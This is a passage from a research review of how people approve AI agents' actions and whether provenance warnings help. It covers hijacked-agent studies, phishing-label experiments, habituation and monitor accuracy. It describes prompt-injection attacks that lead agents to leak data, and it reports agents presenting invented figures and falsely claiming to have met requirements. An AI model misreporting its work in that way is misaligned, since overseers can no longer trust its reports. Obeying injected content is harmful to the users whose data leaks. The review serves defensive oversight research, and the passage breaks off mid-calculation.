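The study also measured whether participants noticed something unusual. They did not decide whether to allow a risky action, and a person who felt uneasy might still have allowed it. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. People who had just dismissed an alert might have reported something unusual because of the alert itself. Without a false-alarm rate, signal detection theory can't separate better judgement from greater suspicion.

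The group sizes are another problem. Li, Dai and colleagues state that random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60, and they don't explain the difference. The percentages for perceived attacks fit the second set of sizes, but only as shares of tasks, not people. At three tasks each, the 183 people in the disclaimer group would have done 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. No whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. The other two rates match 36 and 45 of 180 tasks. The paper's statement that only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack is therefore probably wrong. Its tables show that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, perceived at least one.

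The unequal groups also cast doubt on the comparison, because a random split into three equal groups would not produce them. If the groups differed in their members or tasks, that could account for part of the gap between 8.6% and the other rates. The gap between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks out of 180, which could be due to chance.

With the alert instead of the disclaimer, the share of people who noticed that the agent had leaked private information rose from 6.3% to 40% when it wrote cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% when it handled email. If the 60 people in the alert group were split evenly, about 20 did each task, so 15% is three people. Email is the task closest to the invoice case, and most people doing it missed the leak even though the alert interrupted them.

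As the paper describes them, none of these warnings traced the agent's output to its source. Li, Dai and colleagues recommend "actionable provenance" in their discussion but did not test it.

### Labels and warnings on email

Email offers the best field evidence on labelling data by its origin, because many organisations mark messages from outside with a tag such as "[EXTERNAL]". Experiments on these tags studied how people decide whether to trust a message, not whether to approve an agent's action. But they were large and randomised, and they observed employees at work who did not know they were in an experiment.

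Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly selected employees. A third of these employees saw no warning on the emails, a third saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and a third saw a detailed warning that gave reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's displayed name and actual address, or between a link's text and its destination.

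| | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a link or attachment | 3,964 | 1,427 | 1,289 |
| Dangerous actions | 2,994 | 998 | 893 |

Dangerous actions were further steps taken after the click, such as submitting a password or enabling macros in an attached document. The short warning reduced them by 67% and the detailed one by 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

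This result strongly supports warnings but is discouraging for explanations. A mismatched sender address is provenance information, and adding it to a generic warning achieved little. However, the short warning already stated the conclusion, so there was little for the reasons to add. Lain and colleagues also deliberately kept the usual look of Outlook's warnings, so a more radical design might still make better use of the same facts.

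Both warnings stated that an email looked suspicious, so neither was strictly a provenance warning. An external tag is closer to one, since it only tells the reader where the email came from. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, tested both kinds of message at a German university hospital. In May 2024, the hospital sent 7,044 staff a fake offer of a cafeteria voucher. The researchers randomly divided the staff into 12 groups of 587, balanced by type of job. One group saw the plain email, and each of the others received one intervention. The researchers measured whether people entered something in a fake login page and clicked the button.

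In the group without an intervention, 16.5% did so. The shares below are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Notice on the email | Reduction in logins | Share who logged in |
|---|---|---|
| External tag in the subject line | 17% (not significant) | about 14% |
| External tag in the "From" line | 24% (not significant) | about 13% |
| External tag as a banner | 53% | about 8% |
| External tag in all three places | 58% | about 7% |
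| Plain-text phishing warning | 80% | about 3% |
| Coloured phishing warning | 83% | about 3% |
| Coloured warning, with the sender marked as untrustworthy | 94% | about 1% |

The most useful comparison is between the external banner and the plain-text phishing warning. About 46 people logged in despite the banner and about 19 despite the warning, a difference too large to explain by chance. But the hospital already used the plain-text warning, so staff's familiarity with it may have made it more effective. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that staff may not have recognised the small tags as security information, whereas the banner supplied some context.

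The most effective notice combined a judgement with a fact about origin. It replaced the sender's name with a label calling the address untrustworthy, and explained that the system could not verify the address. Tolsdorf and colleagues did not formally test whether this notice worked better than the other warnings. If it did, part of the reason may be that it removed the sender's name, which was a false cue. This fits the earlier argument that an approval prompt should not repeat a description supplied by the attacker.

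An earlier experiment at the same hospital suggests why a discreet tag has so little effect. In January 2024, Tolsdorf and colleagues varied ten features of a phishing email, including whether the sender's address was internal or external, so the address itself already showed the email's provenance. Overall, 26% of staff interacted with the fake login page, and the type of address changed the probability by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant.

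The hospital results probably overstate how well every notice works. Tolsdorf and colleagues tested each one on a single email and did not track how staff treated legitimate messages that carried a notice. In daily use, an external tag would appear on every email from a supplier, a patient or another hospital. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper bound. Lain and colleagues' employees received eight emails over 15 months, so their result is better evidence that warnings can remain effective over time, but they also did not report how often employees wrongly avoided legitimate messages. Neither experiment can show whether people judged emails better or just avoided anything with a notice on it.

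The same notice may also have less effect on an approver than on someone reading email, because refusing an agent's action stops work that the approver asked for, while someone who ignores an unexpected voucher loses very little. The more effective warnings require the system to have already flagged something as suspicious. Lain and colleagues describe them as a tool for emails that a filter rates as suspicious, but not with enough confidence to block. An agent could use them for proposals that its monitor classifies as unknown, but it would still need a detector.

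### Testing the warning alone

Searches for a randomised experiment that varies only the provenance warning on an agent's approval prompt found none. Some studies have come near it.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey of how people decide what data an agent may use. Each permission question carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. Because everyone saw the warning, the survey can't measure its effect.

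Experiments that compare whole permission systems vary something other than provenance information. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with an assistant that attempted 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages. With this mix, the study could measure both unsafe and legitimate approvals, but it concerns permission rules that users write, not the origin of data. The ConLeash study by Li and colleagues also compared whole sets of permission choices, and each participant completed only three tasks with each set.

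Other work on source information does not involve a human approver. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) had a small model controlling an Android phone choose between sharing an approved paragraph and sharing one that contained an injection. When labels identified the approved paragraph, the model never chose the injected one in 24 trials. But the test program approved whichever paragraph the model selected, and the paper states that its counts are not an "approval-error rate".

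Irshad and colleagues propose a user study of their Verifiable Action Card that would measure how many attacks people catch and how tired they become of confirming. It wouldn't isolate the effect of provenance either, because the card also changes several other features of the prompt.

A proper test would keep the user's restriction, the details of the action and the layout the same for everyone. It would then randomly show no provenance information, a general notice that the action depends on untrusted data, or a specific statement of where one part of the action came from. Many of the harmless proposals would also need to depend on untrusted data. Otherwise the notice would appear only on attacks, and participants could do well by refusing whenever they saw it. In the invoice case, a notice about the vendor's note would also appear when the total was correct, so it could improve an approver's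 judgement only by prompting them to open the file and check.

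## What a warning does to attention, trust and judgement

A warning about the vendor's note can prompt an approver to open report.csv only if they see the warning and treat it as a reason to check, and people often do neither. Researchers have measured several of the reasons, but mostly in related settings: people watching an agent work, people judging an agent's finished answers, doctors using diagnostic software and readers of labelled news comments. None of the experiments below put a provenance warning on an approval prompt, so applying their results to approvers takes some guesswork.

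### Attention that stays on the job

Task absorption is concentrating on finishing a job so intently that little attention is left for anything else, including warnings. Li and colleagues had people work with a hijacked agent in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace. One participant, an IT professional, missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Li and colleagues also attribute the small number of people who noticed the opening disclaimer to absorption, but participants had little to be absorbed in at that point, and people often skip such notices in other settings too. HAT-Lab's tutorial also encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks, to hide that the study was about security, which may have caused some of the absorption.

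Knowing that a task was dangerous did not seem to help participants notice attacks. They gave the manipulated medical report the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise risky tasks but fail to act on what they know. But the ratings came from a questionnaire after the tasks, so they can't show what participants were thinking during the tasks.

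Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built websites with 16 kinds of dark pattern, or manipulative design, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Participants either used the sites themselves or supervised an agent that did, and supervisors could interrupt the agent and take over. When asked whether they had noticed a manipulation, people answered "no" 59% of the time when working alone and 66% of the time when supervising the agent. Several supervisors had looked only at the product the agent picked. Two had inspected only the tab the agent opened and missed manipulated options in the other tabs.

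Yet in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They often stopped it when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they never identified. They had become more willing to refuse actions without noticing any more of the tricks. This caution would help little in the invoice case, because the approver expects an email to the auditor. Participants also almost always reviewed and confirmed an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order.

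Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed only what it was doing. A provenance warning could supply part of the reason.

A visible failure tends to bring people's attention back. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that the automatic checks missed, or had a defect that made the checks fail. People readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. When the checks missed a defect, people often missed it too and stayed confident, because they made only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

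The forbidden email is also a silent defect, and a provenance warning is meant to make it visible. Unlike a failed test, though, a notice that an action depends on supplier text usually doesn't mean that something is wrong.

A warning that attracts attention draws it away from something else. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. When a label stated a face's origin, people's eyes stopped more often and more briefly, but they didn't look for longer in total. An approval prompt is very different from a portrait, but if a designer puts an origin label beside every field, the label on the auditor's address may draw attention away from the attachment.

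### Leaning on the agent's proposal

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person adopts the system's wrong output. It cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) for the underlying idea that trust in the system takes the place of looking for information. An approver makes an error of omission by allowing an email because no warning appeared, and an error of commission by believing a summary that misdescribes the attachment.

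Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a program's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right the first time gave an estimate on the wrong side, as the program had. In 29 others, the program's advice led an expert to correct a mistake.

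The 7% figure understates the danger of a wrong suggestion, because the 560 estimates include all those where the program was right. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the program. Experts sometimes change their minds when they see a borderline image a second time, and no group repeated the task without the program to measure how often that happens.

Anchoring is the pull that a number or suggestion exerts on a later judgement. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

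w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees a suggestion of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related model to all the answers and found, leaving out a constant,

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × the expert's first estimate + 0.44 × the program's estimate.

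With the countdown running, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Without it they were 0.57 and 0.41.

Part of that 0.44 may reflect accuracy rather than anchoring. An expert who ignored the program's estimate would still tend to land near the truth, as would a decent program, so their answers would agree to some extent. But experts' answers were still pulled toward the program's estimate, though less strongly, when that estimate was poor.

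It was reasonable for the experts to rely on the program, because their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The same habit is dangerous with agents because an attacker chooses where the agent goes wrong. An approver who trusts an agent in proportion to its usual accuracy will trust it just as much when somebody has hijacked it.

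The pathologists had at least made their own estimate beforehand, whereas few people who delegate an invoice job have any prior idea of what report.csv should contain. But an approval is mostly a yes or a no, which leaves less room for the agent's proposal to shift someone's judgement partway towards it. Anchoring probably matters most for amounts. Someone who half remembers agreeing to a deposit of 500 may accept 800 because that is the figure in the prompt.

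### Clearer traces and false confidence

If people accept too much because they can't see what an agent did, showing them its work more clearly should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, people used the ordinary trace, a running list of the agent's steps with screenshots, and found it long and tiring. One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one, so the figure on the screen had no source. Only three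 of the six people noticed.

The second study tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little else. Hossain and colleagues suggested a diagram for violations that span several steps. Someone should test whether it reassures people in the same way.

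For the third study, the researchers made a new display that combined the checklist with a list of the agent's assumptions and linked both to the trace. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
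|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because people no longer rejected two correct answers. They caught exactly as many errors as before. They seem to have caught them faster, although the interval for that effect includes zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. The interval for this effect, 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, only just excludes zero and was calculated as if several answers from the same person were independent.

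People's confidence may have come more from wrong information than from clear presentation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even where the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the confidence. In the Consent Ledger experiment, every statement was correct, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better than it did with the conventional prompt. The two results are compatible if a clear display makes people believe whatever it shows. A Ledger that relied on a faulty monitor might then do worse than the log, because people wouldn't read the entries underneath.

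The participants in all three studies were employees of a large technology company. In the last two, they judged answers to questions and had no actions to approve. They could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, and many did in the third study. This probably reduced the difference in results between the displays.

People's general confidence in their ability to spot AI problems is also a poor guide to whether they will notice one. In HAT-Lab, participants with high confidence noticed something wrong in 8.0% of tasks and those with low confidence in 8.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

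### Warnings that reassure

Some HAT-Lab participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe. Li and colleagues report that people who missed the attacks often trusted the agent more afterwards, and that this increase was greater with the reminder or the alert than with the disclaimer. One participant said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

Ratings of how pleasant the platform was to use follow the same pattern. Among people who missed the attacks, the average was 4.12 with the disclaimer, 4.30 with the reminder and 4.59 with the interrupting alert. Among those who noticed something, it stayed between 3.86 and 3.96. Li and colleagues welcome this result because it suggests that users value an interruption that protects them, but the highest rating came from people whom the alert had failed to protect. These ratings don't directly measure trust, and the study's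 unexplained group sizes make any comparison between its warnings uncertain. Still, it is plausible that people who see an alert and dismiss it learn that the system is checking for attacks, and then check less carefully themselves.

A provenance warning could easily have this effect. An approver who reads that an action depends on a vendor's note might assume that the system has inspected the note and would have stopped the action if the note were malicious. Stating what the system has not checked might prevent this, but nobody appears to have tested such wording on approvers.

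Li and colleagues call this pattern "transparency preference" and list it among six failure modes that they drew from participants' behaviour and comments. Task absorption is another. In partial verification, people check the first few things an agent does and trust the rest. In utility override, they see a risk and accept it because the agent is so useful. In algorithmic adherence, they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe. In vigilance degradation, good experiences make them less careful over time. The researchers propose that these failures reinforce one another, starting with an agent's usefulness and ending with a user who no longer exercises any judgement. That is plausible, but each person used the platform for about 40 minutes, too short a time to observe such a decline.

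The study doesn't clearly show that distrust makes people more alert. People with low trust in the agent's correctness during a task noticed something wrong 23% of the time, compared with 7% of people with higher trust. Distrust may have made them more alert, but noticing something wrong may also have lowered their trust. Initial trust should help show which came first, but two of the study's analyses of it conflict. In one, people who noticed an attack had started with lower trust than those who didn't (3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96). In the other, people with low and high initial trust noticed at almost identical rates (8.2% and 8.3%).

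### Actions that carry no warning

When only some pieces of content carry a warning, people find the rest more credible. Pennycook and colleagues described this implied truth effect, and Mitrevska and colleagues summarise earlier research on it. The effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. This evidence concerns media content. Whether the effect occurs with agent actions is unknown, but it seems likely, because an approver who often sees provenance warnings has good reason to relax when a prompt has none.

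How much this matters depends on how many bad actions the warnings cover. Suppose that, with no warnings anywhere, approvers allow 50% of forbidden proposals. After the system introduces warnings, they allow 30% of the forbidden proposals that carry one and 60% of those that don't. If c is the share of forbidden proposals with a warning, then

unsafe approval rate = 0.3c + 0.6(1 − c).

This is below 50% only if c is greater than one third. With less coverage, the warnings do net harm, even though each one works well where it appears. The rates are invented, but the same trade-off arises whenever the absence of a warning reassures people.

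Provenance warnings could well have poor coverage, since they do not appear when the model goes wrong with no outsider involved or when a developer has forgotten to label a tool.

Label creep would leave few actions without a warning, so approvers would less often be reassured by a missing one. But when nearly every action carries a warning, approvers can get used to warnings and stop paying attention to them. Designers can make warnings more selective to avoid this, but a missing warning will then be more reassuring.

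One solution is to label every action, so that the approver never sees one without a label. Mitrevska and colleagues make a case for labelling human-made images as well as AI-generated ones. They also cite an experiment in which readers trusted Airbnb profiles with an AI label less, but only when they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. People evidently judge a label by comparison with the other items they see. Labelling every action on an approval prompt would mean adding a positive label such as "from a trusted source", and positive labels cause a separate problem.

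### Labels that replace judgement

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. They randomly assigned each participant to see the comments with no source label or with a label attributing them to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. In fact, people with AI assistance had written all the comments. Participants rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale.

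| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to their ratings. People rated sound comments about 1.4 points above flawed ones when there was no label, but only about 0.5 points above them when there was a human label. People who saw the human labels also finished in 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits with their relying on the label and thinking less about the argument. The result held when the researchers counted only participants who correctly remembered their label.

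People were much less critical of a comment when it was attributed to a human than when it had no label, but attributing it to an AI made them no more critical. If trust labels work the same way, marking data "trusted" will greatly reduce scrutiny, while marking it "untrusted" will add little. Approvers might then read a file marked as coming from the company's own ledger less critically than an unmarked file, even though its origin doesn't justify sending raw rows to an auditor.

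This study of news comments is weak evidence about how approvers would respond to labels. A "human" label doesn't mean the same thing as a "trusted" one, and the participants had nothing at stake. Each participant also saw the same kind of label throughout, whereas an approver would see trusted and untrusted items side by side and might respond to the contrast. Still, the finding suggests that designers should test reassuring labels at least as carefully as warnings.

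Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models. The models differed in how harshly they rated fallacies, but their ratings did not differ significantly between labels. This gives some support to automated reviewers, which might use a trust label without being overly influenced by it.

### Whether expertise helps

A company might hope to avoid these problems by choosing technically skilled approvers. Li and colleagues argue that this could backfire. They describe an "expert's paradox", in which specialists concentrate on the quality of what an agent produces and take the integrity of its process for granted. Their evidence is that technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants with all three warnings. At three tasks per person, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

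| Warning | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 tasks (9.6%) |
| Reminder | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

The study gives no significance test for these differences. Across all rows, professionals noticed something in 12.3% of tasks and other participants in 15.2%. Even if every task counts as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points in the professionals' favour to 7.4 points against them. The most striking figures come from two coding tasks, where professionals noticed 0% and 9.1% of attacks and the others noticed 8.1% and 13.5%. Those percentages would fit groups of about 22 and 37 people, which would mean the first gap comes from three people. So the data don't establish the paradox that professionals notice less than others.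 They do make it unlikely that technical staff are much better than other people at noticing a hijacked agent, which is a problem for a company that relies on them to do so.

The evidence for a difference by education is firmer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, a difference not easily explained by chance. But education is a poor measure of expertise in any of the nine tasks.

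In the pathology study, by contrast, experts with more years of practice relied less on the program, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This may be because the pathologists had spent years making the same judgement as the program, whereas programmers have no comparable practice in noticing that a hidden note has changed an agent's behaviour. If so, the best approver for the auditor's email would be an accountant who can recognise summary totals at a glance, rather than a security engineer.

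### Cheaper checks, earlier judgements and practice

If people skip checks because checking is tedious, designers can make checking easier. HAT-Lab offers some support for that explanation, because its interrupting alert had the largest effects where participants could check quickly. In the web search task, 9.8% of participants noticed a problem with the disclaimer and 50% with the alert. In a travel task, where an attacker had inflated one company's fare, the figures were 7.9% and 15%. Participants had to work through the prices to discover the inflated fare, and the alert didn't do this for them. Li and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in many other ways, so it remains a hypothesis.

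For the invoices, a simple check would be a preview of the attachment inside the prompt. The approver could tell twenty rows of individual invoices from a table of totals without opening anything. The preview would have to come from the file itself, since a description can be wrong, as the green ticks were. A preview would not help with a wrong total, which looks just like a right one. It would also take up space on a screen that already has to hold the restriction, the recipient and the warning. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people liked being able to jump from a claim to its evidence, but several still found the amount to verify overwhelming.

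Showing alternatives might counter the tunnel vision that comes with supervising an agent. A participant in the dark-pattern study wanted the agent to show its top three choices and wait for the user to decide. This approach suits shopping better than email, where there is often only one possible action.

A more demanding remedy is to ask for the approver's judgement before showing them the agent's proposal. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe them as ways to make people engage more deliberately with a problem before or while they receive AI help. In the invoice case, the system might ask "What should the auditor's file contain?" before displaying the request. Someone who has just typed "one total per supplier" is less likely to overlook raw rows.

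The pathology experts had all made an independent estimate at least two weeks earlier, but their final answers still moved almost halfway towards the program's. An approver's earlier judgement may therefore need to be recent, or on the screen beside the proposal. The Consent Ledger already does something similar by quoting the user's original restriction, a judgement the user made before the agent began, which requires no extra effort from them.

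HAT-Lab's creators favour practice in a "security flight simulator", where people face a simulated attack and learn about it afterwards. With the reminder and the alert, over 90% of participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. These were the people who needed the lesson least, and they reported only an intention. The study did not measure whether they later approved actions differently at work.

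Asking for a judgement first has the most obvious drawback of these remedies, because it returns part of the work the user delegated. A person might tolerate the question once a day before a payment, but not before every file edit. Asking first also assumes that the user has an expectation to record, but someone who hands the agent a shared to-do list may have none.

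## Whether warnings keep working when they are frequent and attacks are rare

The experiments on agents described so far gave people a few tasks or decisions each, and at least half of these usually contained an attack or an error. At work, an approver may answer hundreds of harmless approval prompts before a malicious one arrives, if one ever does. A warning that helps in a 20-minute experiment may not help at work, because people get used to it and nearly every warning they check turns out to be a false alarm.

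### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic published the largest dataset on this in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, in which a classifier decides on most actions, would become the default in Claude Code. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click through reflexively. The 97% alone is weak evidence of that, because if 1 request in 1,000 were malicious and users wanted all the others, a perfectly careful approver would approve 99.9%.

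Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues attributed 80 of their 290 reports partly to users approving everything automatically.

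Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding job in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The full breakdown, calculated from Anthropic's figures, is:

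| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Testers refused only 6 of them, or 5%. Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The later figure is close to the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject, which suggests the testers were by then barely distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the swap at random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts before the swap, they would account for part of the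 drop.

None of the testers saw a provenance warning, so the experiment measures how people respond to ordinary prompts, not whether a warning would have helped. The results also omit how often testers approved legitimate actions. Anthropic sells the system that performed better and published the results in its post announcing the new default.

The testers were not doing their own work either, and had none of their own files to lose, which may have made them more careless than usual. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, describe the same problem in research on browser warnings. In two laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox warning about a website's security certificate. In ordinary use, people clicked through a slightly reworded version 33% of the time. More than 40% of participants in one of the laboratory studies said the setting had influenced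 them.

### How people get used to a warning

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt that is repeated without consequence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with each repetition.

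Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people through five daily sessions in a scanner. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four different forms, with changes such as a red background or a jiggling animation. Their eyes stopped on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded in an earlier report of the study, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, that single-session experiments are a valid guide to habituation over longer periods.

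A scanner can measure attention but not decisions, so the researchers also ran a field experiment for the 2018 paper. They built an app store and had 102 students install and rank three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. Students first passed a quiz on four permissions that they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They saw about five permission warnings a day. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

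The statistical model behind these results gives the effect of each additional warning. With the fixed design,

odds of refusing after n warnings = odds at the start × e^(−0.027n).

With the changing design, the exponent is −0.012n. A student who begins by refusing 87% of forbidden apps would, after 50 warnings, refuse about 63% with the fixed design and 79% with the changing one.

These students grew careless even though they had an easier job than most approvers. They knew exactly what to look for, the warning stated it plainly, and 37% of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. Habituation may not fully explain this, because students who installed a forbidden app saw nothing bad happen and may have concluded that ignoring the warnings was harmless. People who approve an agent's actions could reach the same conclusion, because a leaked file often has no visible effect on the person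 who allowed the leak.

### The browser warnings that people heeded

People don't ignore all frequent warnings. Akhawe and Felt recorded how users of Chrome and Firefox responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in mid-2013. This is the share of warnings that people clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
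| Site's security certificate is faulty | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, likewise found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings.

The malware and phishing warnings relied on a list that was almost always right. Certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless website was misconfigured. People may have learned this difference, although the warnings also differed in wording and in the threat they described.

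Akhawe and Felt found signs of habituation in Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common error made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those 57% of the time. People also dismissed the most common error faster. But these differences may instead have arisen because expired certificates were more surprising, since they usually appear on sites that worked properly before.

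Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how the researchers counted. Firefox could remember a user's exception for a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who turned back once from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates for agent actions have a similar problem, because an "always allow" button removes later approvals from the count.

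Users opened Chrome's explanation of the certificate error in 1.6% of cases. If an approval prompt put its provenance information behind a "learn more" link, very few approvers would probably see it.

### Months of approving an agent's work

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used about seven months of data to study 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

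Approval of changes written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers also commented less. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, since people often comment to point out problems. Code review is also slower than answering an approval prompt. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because reviewers had more work waiting.

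In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of 107 developers said they had become less careful about agents' permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Almost half said they read requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care is probably lower.

The same survey suggests that high-risk or unexpected requests can still get people's attention. More than three quarters of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. An approver would expect an email to the company's auditor during a job for the auditor, so surprise would not prompt a closer look.

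### How often a warning is right

Even a person who never tired would find that most warnings were false alarms. Let p be the share of actions that are malicious, h the share of malicious actions that trigger a warning, and f the share of harmless actions that trigger one. Then

share of warnings that are right = p·h ÷ [p·h + (1 − p)·f].

If 1 action in 1,000 is malicious, a monitor that catches 89% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 4.2% of harmless ones is right in about 1 alert in 48. The 89% is auto mode's result in the tester experiment. The 1 in 1,000 and the 4.2% are assumptions, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how often real users' agents attempt something malicious.

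Now suppose that 40% of actions depend on untrusted data and that every malicious action is among them. A provenance warning on all of these actions is right in 1 case in 400. For 100,000 actions, of which 100 are malicious, the totals are:
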